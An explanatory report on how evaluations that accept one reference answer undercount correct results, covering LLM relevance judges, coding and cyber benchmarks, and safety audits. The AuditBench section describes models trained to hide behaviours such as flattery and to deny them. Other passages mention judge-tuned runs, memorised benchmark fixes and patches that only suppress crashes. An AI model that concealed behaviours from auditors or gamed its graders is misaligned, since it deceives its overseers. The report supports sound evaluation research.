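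The team then used the method at JPMorganChase to choose a search system for financial news. Over four weeks, they compared 62 configurations on 303 questions for about $800. The five best were all hybrids, with mean average precision between 0.454 and 0.461. The team chose the second-best because it was cheaper and faster than the best. An error that favoured all hybrids would matter much more to this decision than one that swapped the top two.

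### Order among the best systems

A high correlation over all systems can hide mistakes in ranking the best ones, which developers usually have to choose between. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, examined GPT-4's labels for the TREC deep learning tracks of 2019 to 2023. They compared τ with rank-biased overlap, which they set to depend mostly on the first three or four systems. For nDCG on the 2020 collection, τ was 0.90 but the overlap was only 0.54. For average precision on the 2019 collection, the figures were 0.62 and 0.11. Some runs across the five collections moved by more than 40 places in the ranking.

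Otero and colleagues also tested which pairs of runs differed significantly. Among the pairs with no significant difference under human labels, 54% to 94% differed significantly under GPT-4's labels. This was partly because GPT-4 had labelled more queries, which makes small differences easier to detect. With equal numbers of queries, the range was still 36% to 72%. They call these false positives, although some may be real differences that the human labels were too few to detect.

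The larger problem with the study is that people and GPT-4 labelled different queries. In 2019, for instance, people judged 43 queries and GPT-4 judged another 157. Some of the movement must therefore come from the difference in queries, but the study doesn't measure how much.

*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compares model and human labels for the same queries and passages. The model labels come from GPT-4o with UMBRELA, a widely used judging prompt. For mean average precision, τ was between 0.85 and 0.95 in the same five years, against 0.62 to 0.85 in the study by Otero and colleagues. The two studies also differ in their models and prompts, but the higher τ suggests that the different queries explain a good part of the disagreement in Otero's study. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's labels put the ten best systems of one collection in the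 same order as human labels did.

Otero and colleagues probably overstate the judge's errors, but they are right that τ over all systems is weak evidence of how well the judge ranks the top few. A developer who wants to know whether a judge can separate the two best systems has to test it on systems that are as close in performance as those two.

### Query words, topics and generous grades

Some language models judge a passage relevant merely because it contains the query. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi et al., 2024) tested nine models on passages of 100 random words with a search query inserted at a random point. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 labelled about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant", and it made this mistake less often when the prompt asked for an explanation. GPT-4o did well on the random-word passages, but all nine models did worse when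 the query was inserted into real passages that were not relevant.

Real search collections don't consist of random words, but keyword search such as BM25 returns passages because they contain the question's words, so a judge with this weakness would tend to overrate it. BM25 already has an advantage on back-generated questions that borrow their gold passage's wording, and such a judge could add to it.

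The same study found that most models accepted more passages than people did. People judged 33% of the passages relevant, while GPT-4 with the basic prompt accepted 53% and Cohere's Command-R+ 84%. People agreed with 92% of GPT-4's rejections but only 56% of its acceptances. This is a problem when repairing a gold set, because the repair adds the passages that the judge accepts. GPT-4o accepted 32%, almost the same share as people, so the tendency isn't inevitable. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes.

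Judges can also be too strict. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (Mohtadi and Demartini, 2026) grouped query-passage pairs by meaning and compared four models' labels with people's in each group. Disagreement was concentrated in certain groups, and the queries with the most disagreement often asked for definitions, concerned policies or were ambiguous. For a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, people accepted passages on coverage of breathing devices such as CPAP machines, while the models rejected them. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 rejected relevant passages more often than they accepted irrelevant ones.

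Errors of this kind don't average out as a developer adds questions. If a company's employees mostly ask about policies, a judge that reads policy questions too narrowly will make the same mistake throughout the evaluation. The mistake will change the order of systems only if one system retrieves more of the wrongly rejected passages than the others do.

### Judges that resemble the systems they grade

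Ranking passages and judging them are nearly the same task, since both require estimating how relevant a passage is. Suppose a reranker sorts passages by a model's scores, and a judge uses the same scores to label every passage above some threshold as relevant. All the passages labelled relevant are then at the top of the reranker's list, so its average precision is 1, even if the scores are poor estimates of relevance.

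To test how far this happens, Meng and colleagues turned eight rerankers from the MonoT5, RankLLaMA and Rank1 families into judges, and had each one grade the results of BM25 and all eight rerankers. The judges outperformed UMBRELA in 40% to 50% of the comparisons with human labels, but they rated the rerankers they were built from highest, followed by others from the same family. Judges from the older families, MonoT5 and RankLLaMA, also rated each other's rerankers above Rank1, so using one of them to fill the gaps in DL19 could have preserved the error that missing labels had caused there. Many of the judges also overrated BM25 compared with UMBRELA.

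A language model judge can favour the same passages as a system built on a different model. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Balog, Metzler and Qin had Gemini models grade rerankers built on several language models and "oracle" rankings that sorted passages by their human labels. On DL19, the best oracle had an nDCG of 0.892 with human labels, and the best reranker had 0.747. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the oracle had 0.864 and the reranker had 0.947.

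This is less clear evidence of a bias towards rerankers based on language models than Balog and colleagues believe. The oracles have the same kind of advantage with human labels that a reranker has with its own, so an oracle sorted by one assessor's labels would also lose points if a second person judged the passages. A comparison between real systems is more convincing. On the 2020 collection, a Gemini reranker came third under human labels, with no significant difference from the first, but came first by a significant margin when Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge.

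The study found no general preference for text written by language models. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote 4,000 passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro did not grade the new versions higher. This is reassuring for benchmarks such as EnterpriseRAG-Bench, where all the documents are synthetic and three LLM judges checked the gold sets.

A developer can also exploit the resemblance deliberately. *Judging the Judges* (2025) warns of circular evaluation and describes a run at TREC 2024 that scored consistently higher with automatic labels than with manual ones. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) reports that the team behind the run reranked the pooled documents with a model prompted to act as a relevance judge. The run came 5th with UMBRELA's labels and 28th with human ones. Across all systems in that task, the two rankings had a τ of about 0.89, so the overall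 agreement did not reveal the problem.

Nelson and colleagues didn't test any rerankers, so their good results apply to embedding models and keyword search, which are less like the judge than rerankers are.

### Written criteria and human labels at the top

Telling a judge more exactly what counts as relevant can make it less generous. TREC topics usually come with a description and a *narrative* explaining which documents to accept, but many LLM judges are given only a short query. For *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) had language models write the missing descriptions and narratives for DL19. The share of documents that four LLM judges graded above zero fell from 70.7% to 59.8%, while human judges graded 44.3% above zero. The LLM judges also agreed with one another somewhat more often.

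The effect on the ranking of systems was smaller. In the test that leaves out one team at a time, a version of τ that gives the top ranks more weight rose from 0.83 to 0.86 for nDCG at 20 but hardly changed for nDCG at 10. Human-written criteria worked better than generated ones. On Robust04, a collection of news stories, one model's agreement with people (κ) was 0.56 with the original topics and at most 0.44 with generated ones. Having the same model write and apply the criteria did no noticeable harm.

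A back-generated question comes with a reference answer, so the judge can check whether a passage supports that answer. This is more exact than judging relevance, but it is still not easy, since the automatic search for repeated facts in long PDF files missed almost half of the known copies.

Otero and Parapar's hybrid pooling adds human labels where they affect the scores most. People judge the top three results of each system. A model uses those judgments to write a narrative for each topic, which then guides the model that judges ranks 4 to 10.

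The table shows how closely each method matched the full set of human labels in determining which pairs of systems differ significantly. The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Labels | DL19 | DL20 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the top three, nobody judges the rest | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| A model judges the rest without guidance | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
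| A model judges the rest with a narrative based on relevant documents | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Without guidance, the model's labels were worse than no labels on every collection. With a narrative, they clearly helped on DL19 and DL20, but leaving the gaps unfilled was still slightly better on TREC-8, whose documents are much longer. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a stronger one might well have helped on TREC-8 too.

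Otero and Parapar argue that human labels for the top-ranked results also limit circularity, because systems compete hardest at those ranks. This protection lasts only if people also judge each new system's top three results. Otherwise, its top results have only the model's labels, while those of older systems have human ones.

### When a judge reduces bias

The effect of a judge on a hit rate depends on two error rates. As before, let *T* be a system's true hit rate and *u* its share of false misses. Let *s* be the share of false misses that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of real failures in which it wrongly accepts one of the returned passages. If the judge checks every observed failure,

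new score = *T* − (1 − *s*)*u* + *f*(1 − *T*)

When *s* and *f* are the same for systems A and B, the difference between their new scores is

(1 − *f*)(*T*<sub>B</sub> − *T*<sub>A</sub>) − (1 − *s*)(*u*<sub>B</sub> − *u*<sub>A</sub>)

The judge multiplies the true difference by 1 − *f* and the distortion from false misses by 1 − *s*. Without a judge, both factors are 1. The judge therefore makes the correct order more likely whenever *s* is larger than *f*, meaning that it accepts something more often in a false miss than in a real failure. This condition is easy to meet, which helps explain why GPT-3.5 could rank systems well even though it often disagreed with people about individual documents.

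In the earlier example, A has a true hit rate of 80% and B 85%, but false misses lower their scores to 70% and 65%. A judge with *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 raises the scores to 80% and 82.5%, which correctly puts B first. But if A were a reranker built on the same model as the judge, they might share so many mistakes that *f* would be 0.3 for A. A's score would then be 84%, and the judge's errors would wrongly put A first again.

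An LLM judge is a good way to label the unlabelled results when comparing embedding models with one another, provided that it grades all their results with the same prompt. It is risky when only some of the systems use a model related to the judge, or when a developer has tuned one of them on the judge's labels. The risk is intermediate when comparing keyword search with dense retrieval, because the outcome depends on how easily the judge accepts passages that repeat the question's words.

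The judge has to be much stricter when the hit rate itself must be accurate, for instance to decide whether a system is ready for use. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of useless passages and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one result in 23% of the searches where all five are useless. These mistakes alone would add 9 points to a true hit rate of 60%. A second model won't reveal the errors if it makes the same ones, so the judge's error rates have to be measured on passages that people have also judged, separately for each kind of system.

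## Capability evaluations that accept one reference answer

Single-gold scoring also occurs outside retrieval. Many capability evaluations record one correct result per task, equivalent to the gold passage, such as the developers' patch for a bug, a known security flaw in a program, or the answer that somebody wrote a question from. A system's score is again its true success rate minus its rate of false misses, which here are tasks it solves in a way the evaluation doesn't accept.

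A search system chooses from a fixed collection of documents, but a system that fixes bugs writes its own patch, and the number of possible patches is unlimited. Even a pool of patches from fifty earlier systems would probably not contain the next system's patch. Recall also becomes meaningless, because nobody can count the valid patches.

Evaluators of code can make up for having only one reference answer by running the submitted code. An automatic check works on patches that nobody has seen before, so the evaluation doesn't need a list of accepted patches. Like an LLM judge, though, the check can be too strict or too lenient.

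### Tests written for one patch

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from real problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects, so it isn't synthetic. A model receives the problem report and the code from before the fix. Its patch must pass the tests that came with the developers' fix, which the model never sees, as well as older tests of the rest of the program. The tests that came with the fix sometimes check details of it that the report doesn't mention. In 2024, OpenAI described many of them as "overly specific". It had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

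OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults survived that review. OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks it did not solve consistently. At least six engineers then examined each task.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details of the developers' own fix | 35.5% | 49 |
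| Tests require functions that the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any of these | 59.4% | 82 |

In one task of the first kind, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In a task of the second kind, the developers had fixed three problems at once. The task describes only one, but the tests cover all three.

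OpenAI's 59.4% figure covers only the tasks that o3 had trouble with, not the whole benchmark. Faulty tests are one cause of such trouble, so they should be more common in this group than among the other 362 tasks. If none of those 362 had a faulty test, the rate for the benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true rate is probably closer to 16% than to 59%, because the tests for the other tasks repeatedly accepted at least one model's solutions, although they might still reject other valid solutions.

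OpenAI classified tasks rather than the patches that models submitted, so 16.4% is not a false-miss rate. A false miss is a working patch that the tests reject. On a task with faulty tests, a model may still write a bad patch and correctly fail, or happen to choose the required name and pass.

Some models pass because they have memorized the developers' fix. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorization, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for at least some problems.

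This favors models that saw more of the benchmark in training, much as copied wording favors keyword search. These models have fewer false misses because their patches resemble the reference more closely, not because they are better at programming. The advantage could easily decide the order of the best models. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model that had never seen them could score at most 83.6%, and the highest score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI didn't publish a corrected ranking, so the effect on the order is unknown.

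OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which also draws its tasks from the history of real software. It withdrew that advice after a second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

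"Broken" includes tasks whose tests are too lenient, which raise scores instead of lowering them. Engineers reported this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Models also often pass broken tasks. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 27% to 34% of tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. This audit doesn't give a false-miss rate or a corrected ranking either.

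### Real flaws next to planted ones

The AI Cyber Challenge avoided many false misses by giving points for results that the organisers hadn't foreseen. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran this competition for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them synthetic and modelled on past flaws. The programs also contained real flaws that nobody had planted.

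DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results. Zhang, Park and colleagues later analysed the competition's data in *SoK* (2026) and counted more of the unplanned flaws.

| | Planted flaws | Unplanned flaws, DARPA's count | Unplanned flaws, later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one team | 54 | 18 | 25 |
| Patched by at least one team | 43 | 11 | 12 |

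If the organisers had accepted only planted flaws, they would have ignored between 25% (18 of 72) and 32% (25 of 79) of the distinct flaws that the systems found. This range is the closest figure to a false-miss rate for this competition, but it covers all seven teams together. Each team's rate would depend on how many of these flaws it had found.

Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a flaw counts, planted or not, if a team submits an input that crashes the program when run through one of the supplied test programs. In challenges about a recent change to the code, the change must have introduced or exposed the flaw. The organisers compiled the list of flaws afterwards from the teams' results and their own planted flaws.

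This procedure resembles pooling, and it works here because a program contains a limited number of flaws, even though each flaw has countless possible fixes. The organisers also combined the teams' results to check patches, requiring each patch to stop every crashing input that any team had submitted for the same flaw. An input from one team could therefore expose a weak patch by another.

Unplanned flaws could have affected the final ranking. Zhang and colleagues report that demonstrating a flaw earned up to 2 points, patching it up to 6, and correctly linking the two up to 4 more. One unplanned flaw was therefore worth up to 12 points, while only 8.7 points separated second place from third.

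The winning team would have come first even without points for the unplanned flaws. It led by 173 points, and finding all 25 flaws and submitting all 12 patches, with full points once for each, would have earned it 170. Neither DARPA nor Zhang and colleagues give a ranking without the unplanned flaws, so it isn't known whether any lower places would have changed.

The rule still gives no credit for real flaws that the supplied test programs can't reach or that don't cause a crash. Five further challenges had no such test programs, and the organisers didn't score them.

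Automatic checks can also be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI coding agents the 63 planted flaws and inputs that triggered them, then had two people review each patch that passed all the automatic checks. Among these patches, 20 of the 53 by Claude Code, a general coding agent, were wrong (38%), as were 26 of the 57 by a simple agent specialised in security (46%). Some of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover. An evaluation that accepts every patch that passes may therefore reject few correct patches and still give a misleading score.

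### Finding a flaw other than the target

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about which flaw counts. It uses 1,507 real flaws that developers had already fixed in 188 open-source projects. An agent receives the old code and a short description of one flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The input has to crash the old code but not the fixed version. If the fixed version crashes too, the agent has probably triggered some other flaw, and the attempt counts as a failure.

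In the main evaluation, agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the repaired version. When Wang and colleagues tried these on the latest versions of the programs, 35 still caused a crash. Those crashes came from 9 previously unreported flaws (the paper's introduction says 10). The agents received no credit for any of them in the benchmark score.

Whether these are false misses depends on what the score is meant to measure. The task was to reproduce the described flaw, and finding a different flaw doesn't do that. But a reader who takes the score as a measure of how well an agent finds flaws will underestimate the agent's ability.

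A smaller group of 18 cases were clearly false misses. The agent had triggered the right flaw, but the patched program still crashed because the developers' fix, which served as the reference, was incomplete. Wang and colleagues corrected these cases by comparing against a later version that fully fixed the flaw. They don't say how the 759 inputs were divided among the agents, so they give no false-miss rate for each agent and no ranking that includes the other flaws.

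*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, makes such a comparison possible. It used 920 real flaws from 139 projects, but agents weren't told what to look for. Each agent had to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it and repair the code. The main score counts any flaw if the agent's input crashes the original program, the agent's patch stops that crash and the program's other tests still pass. A second score counts a result only if the patch also stops the crash caused by the recorded flaw.

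The table shows both scores as a percentage of tasks. The first five rows use an early version with 615 tasks, and the last three use all 920. Each run had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes.

| Agent | Any flaw | Recorded flaw | Difference in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.6 | 5.0 | 17.6 | 78% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 20.7 | 6.5 | 14.2 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.2 | 7.6 | 11.6 | 60% |
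| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Claude Code | 10.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in OpenHands | 5.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 22.2 | 43.7 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 20.5 | 23.3 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 59% |

Crediting only the recorded flaw would remove more than half of every agent's successes. This isn't surprising, since a large program often has several flaws and the agents couldn't know which one the benchmark recorded. If a program had three flaws equally easy to find and the benchmark recorded one, an agent that found a single flaw would miss the recorded one two thirds of the time.

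The difference between the scores measures the false-miss rate, though it probably overstates it slightly. An agent might find the recorded flaw but repair it only partly, so that its own input no longer causes a crash but the reference input still does. Such a patch should fail the second test. Shi and colleagues also found that a small fraction of the patches only blocked the crash without fixing the underlying fault, yet the main rule counts these as successes.

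The order of the three best agents in the early version reverses between the main rule and the narrow rule. Chance could explain part of this. Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 3.4 points under the main rule and trails it by 2.6 points under the narrow rule, with standard errors of about 2.3 and 1.4 if the scores are treated as independent. The difference in false misses is better established, because Gemini lost 6.0 points more to them than Opus did, three times the standard error of about 2.0.

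Cost also affects the order. Opus cost more to run than the others, and more than half of its runs stopped at the $10 limit. Without that limit, it succeeded on 34.1% of the tasks under the main rule.

The newer agents rank in the same order under both rules, but GPT-5.4's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro shrinks from 22.1 points to 1.7. This matters when developers use such a benchmark to judge whether a model could be dangerous. Under the narrow rule, GPT-5.4 appears to succeed on fewer than a quarter of the programs, although it found and repaired a flaw in about two thirds.

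Comparing an agent's patch with the developers' patch would be even stricter. Shi and colleagues observed that many successful patches removed the same cause as the original fix but at a different place in the code. They expect grading by similarity to wrongly reject most valid repairs, although they don't give a number.

### Questions written backwards from an answer

BrowseComp, a benchmark that OpenAI researchers released in 2025, tests whether an AI agent can find obscure facts on the web. People wrote its 1,266 questions, so it isn't synthetic, but they started with an answer and combined clues that lead to it, much as a model works backwards when it writes a question from a passage. The answers are hard to find, but an agent's response is easy to check against the recorded answer.

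Writing a question backwards from its answer guarantees that the recorded answer fits the clues, but not that it is the only one. Suppose a question asks for a footballer, and each clue is true of one player in ten, independently of the other clues. Among 100,000 players, about one other player would fit five clues, while with seven clues there would be only about a 1% chance that another player fits. A writer can therefore make a second answer unlikely by adding clues, but real clues are rarely independent, and a writer can't easily search the whole web for other answers that fit.

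BrowseComp records each question and its answer, but not the pages that support the answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma et al., 2025) added those pages so that researchers could test search systems on a fixed collection.

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. The model returned no usable evidence for 124 questions.
2. They downloaded the pages and dropped another 137 questions for which at least one page wasn't available.
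3. Fourteen students checked the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the text that supported each clue and decided whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up.
4. The 830 questions that passed have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, of which 2.9 contain the answer itself.
5. To make the search harder, the researchers had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, sent these to Google and added the results to the collection as negatives.

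The students spent more than 400 hours on this, and when they checked samples of one another's work, their agreement averaged more than 80%. Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. People reviewed the questions it missed and confirmed that the documents supported the recorded answers.

All these checks are good at finding wrong answers in the benchmark but poor at finding missing ones. The model and the students both knew the recorded answer and looked for pages that supported it. A second answer that fitted every clue would rarely have come up, and an agent that returned it would be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

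The evidence labels can be incomplete too, but this affects an agent's main score less. A language model grades the final answer against the recorded one, so an agent that reaches the right answer through an unlabelled page still gets full credit for the answer, but loses credit on the separate scores for the documents it found and the sources it cited. Some of the negatives may also be valid evidence. They came from Google searches on parts of the question, and the students' task was to check only the evidence.

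Chen and colleagues tested the effect of unlabelled documents by adding web pages from another collection, which increased the total from about 100,000 to 9.8 million. They treated all the new pages as irrelevant.

| Search system | nDCG at 10, original collection | nDCG at 10, larger collection | Correct answers by Qwen3-32B, original | Correct answers by Qwen3-32B, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
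| BM25 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 20.3% | 16.4% | 10.4% | 7.1% |

The dense system had a lower nDCG, and the agent that used it also gave fewer correct answers. This suggests that the new pages were mostly distractions, though some could be valid evidence, and these false misses might have lowered the nDCG. The agent was also weak and searched only about once per question, so a stronger one might have made better use of the new pages.

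The search systems ranked in the same order both times, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the small collection is adequate for comparing them. This is reasonable evidence about the collection's size but not about missing labels, because both comparisons used the same evidence labels. A better test would use a collection that was not built around the questions.

*CORE* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, describes a version of BrowseComp-Plus that uses an independently built collection of 553 million web documents with its own evidence labels. The paper also uses a set of 232 BrowseComp questions whose evidence comes from Wikipedia. These questions average only 1.7 labelled articles each, compared with 6.1 documents in BrowseComp-Plus. New evidence labels can correct the scores of search systems, but an agent that finds a second valid answer will still be marked wrong unless someone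 adds that answer to the reference.

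## Safety evaluations with one planted fault or one accepted source

Many safety evaluations also record only one right answer, such as a fault that researchers planted or a fact from one document. As in other evaluations, counting a correct but unrecorded answer as wrong lowers the score. A score that is too low can be a cautious mistake or a dangerous one, depending on what the evaluation tests.

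When a test measures a dangerous capability, underestimating the model is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once a model succeeds on half of the tasks in CyberGym-E2E. GPT-5.4 would get the safeguards if any flaw counts, but not if only the recorded flaws count.

In a test of honesty, a false miss is a true answer scored as a fabrication. For example, annotators may label a question unanswerable because the article they were given doesn't contain the answer. A model that answers correctly from another article or from memory is then marked wrong, and its developer may train it to refuse too often.

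In a test of auditing tools, an auditor searches a model for a fault that researchers have trained into it. If the auditor reports a real but different fault, it fails the test, and its tool looks weaker than it is. This underestimate is fairly harmless when a developer is deciding how far to trust audits in general, but it can lead the developer to choose the wrong tool.

### Bugs that people inserted

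OpenAI's CriticGPT is an early case with well-documented scoring. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family to write critiques of ChatGPT's code. They tested it on two sets of bugs:

- For the inserted bugs, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to add subtle mistakes and described each one as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing LLM critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
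- The detected bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes. A contractor had given the answer a low rating during ordinary data collection and had pointed out a clear problem.

Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They judged whether each critique pointed out the particular bug on record. This is single-gold scoring, since a critique gets no credit for finding a different serious bug. They also judged whether the critique missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A critique could therefore get a higher overall rating for finding another real bug, but it would still do badly on the first two criteria if it missed a severe inserted one.

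An advantage of the reference bug was that contractors agreed much more often on whether a critique included it than on the other questions. On ordinary low-rated code with no reference bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Open-ended ratings can also be wrong, because a contractor who can't confirm an obscure but correct claim may rate it as an invented problem.

McAleese and colleagues don't report how often a critique missed the inserted bug but found another real one, so the false-miss rate is unknown. They do mention that contractors occasionally rated a model's critique as more helpful or comprehensive than their own "gold critique", the descriptions of the bugs they had inserted. Since contractors usually overrated their own critiques, this suggests the gold critique was sometimes incomplete.

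There is better evidence that a single reviewer overlooks faults. CriticGPT also examined ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they lowered the rating substantially because of that problem. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and a persuasive critique may have swayed some reviewers, so it isn't the share of all "flawless" answers with a fault.

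The inserted bugs were also harder for people to spot than the naturally occurring "detected" bugs, and more severe on average. Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on detected bugs. One version of CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and on detected bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT. Crediting every true finding on the inserted set would not have fixed this, because the set didn't represent the mistakes ChatGPT makes.

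### Hidden behaviours that researchers planted

Alignment auditing means investigating an AI system for hidden or unintended behaviours. To test auditors, researchers train a model to have a known behaviour and see whether the auditors can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes how these tests developed. In a 2025 test by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues used AI agents as auditors instead later that year.

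AuditBench extends the idea to 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit to it.

1. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions the model, usually with the help of one extra tool.
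2. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent lists ten predictions of what the hidden behaviour is.
3. An LLM judge decides whether any of the ten matches the planted behaviour. If none does, the audit fails.
4. The researchers repeat the audit 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

Allowing ten predictions limits how much a true but unplanted finding can hurt the agent's score, since it takes up only one of the ten. But the agent still gets no credit for the finding and has used part of its 25,000 tokens on it.

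Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so agents may find problems other than the planted ones, "complicating the win criteria". They don't report how often this happens. The scores probably understate how well each tool finds real problems, although they correctly measure how well it finds the planted ones. A false-miss rate from retrieval can't be used instead, because open-ended guesses about a model's behaviour have little in common with retrieved passages.

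The effect could differ between tools. The auditing program Petri, for example, tests a model in many scenarios, and its standard ones mostly involve opportunities for high-stakes sabotage. Agents that could read Petri's results found the planted behaviour in 30.9% of audits, compared with 35.5% for agents that could only chat with the model. Many of the agents with Petri used their questions on ideas such as self-preservation, which the others almost never raised. Sheshadri and colleagues interpret the result as Petri pointing the agents in the wrong direction, but if Llama really has such a tendency, some of the findings made with Petri were true and received no credit.

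Giving credit for every plausible accusation would be a mistake, because a reported fault that wasn't planted can be false. One tool alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have. Agents with this tool succeeded in only 22.3% of audits.

For each planted behaviour, a program in AuditBench writes 50 scenarios that should bring it out, and a language model scores how strongly the tested model displays it. The researchers used this program to confirm that the 14 behaviours were present. They could also run it on the agents' other predictions to check whether the model shows those behaviours, and on the original Llama to find out which faults were there before the training.

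The way researchers plant a behaviour can also favour certain tools, much as borrowed wording favours keyword search. In the most successful tool, a second model writes many text openings for the audited model to continue. Its success rate was 58.0% overall, but 83% to 87% on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. Such models could be expected to reveal the behaviour when they continue a text. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly against confessing, no tool beat plain chatting by more than 2.1 points. A fault that arises by accident in ordinary training may leave no such descriptions, so the ranking of tools on document-trained models could be a poor guide to how well they find accidental faults.

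### Questions that only seem unanswerable

Abstention tests check whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't have the information. If the model must answer only from a given page, an "unanswerable" label is wrong when the annotators overlooked an answer on that page. If the model may search or rely on memory, the label is wrong when an answer exists anywhere.

In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, Asai and Choi (2020) measured both kinds of false label in NQ, the set of Google queries, and TyDi QA, whose questions come from native speakers of 11 languages. The original annotators had searched one Wikipedia article per question and found no answer for about half of the training questions in NQ and 60% of those in TyDi QA.

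The two researchers and five native speakers re-examined 800 of the questions without an answer by searching the whole web. They chose only questions on which the original annotators had all agreed.

| Why the question had no recorded answer | NQ (450 questions) | TyDi QA (350 questions), range over five languages |
|---|---|---|
| The annotators overlooked an answer in the article | 8% | 1% to 18% |
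| A simple factual question came with the wrong article | 25% | 50% to 74% |
| The answer needs a long explanation or several sources | 26% | 2% to 38% |
| The question is unclear or has a false premise | 41% | 6% to 14% |

One question in the first row asks who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day*. The article on the film gives the answer, Vivica A. Fox, but the annotators missed it. A question in the second row asks when the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD. The article on that season doesn't give the date, but another page does.

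For a model that must use only the supplied article, about 8% of the "unanswerable" labels in NQ are therefore false. For a model that may use other sources, about 33% are false, or 59% if long or combined answers count. In TyDi QA, the first two rows total between 54% and 86%, depending on the language. These totals are slightly too high because nobody found an answer anywhere for some factual questions, mostly in Bengali and Telugu. Each language also had only 50 or 100 questions.

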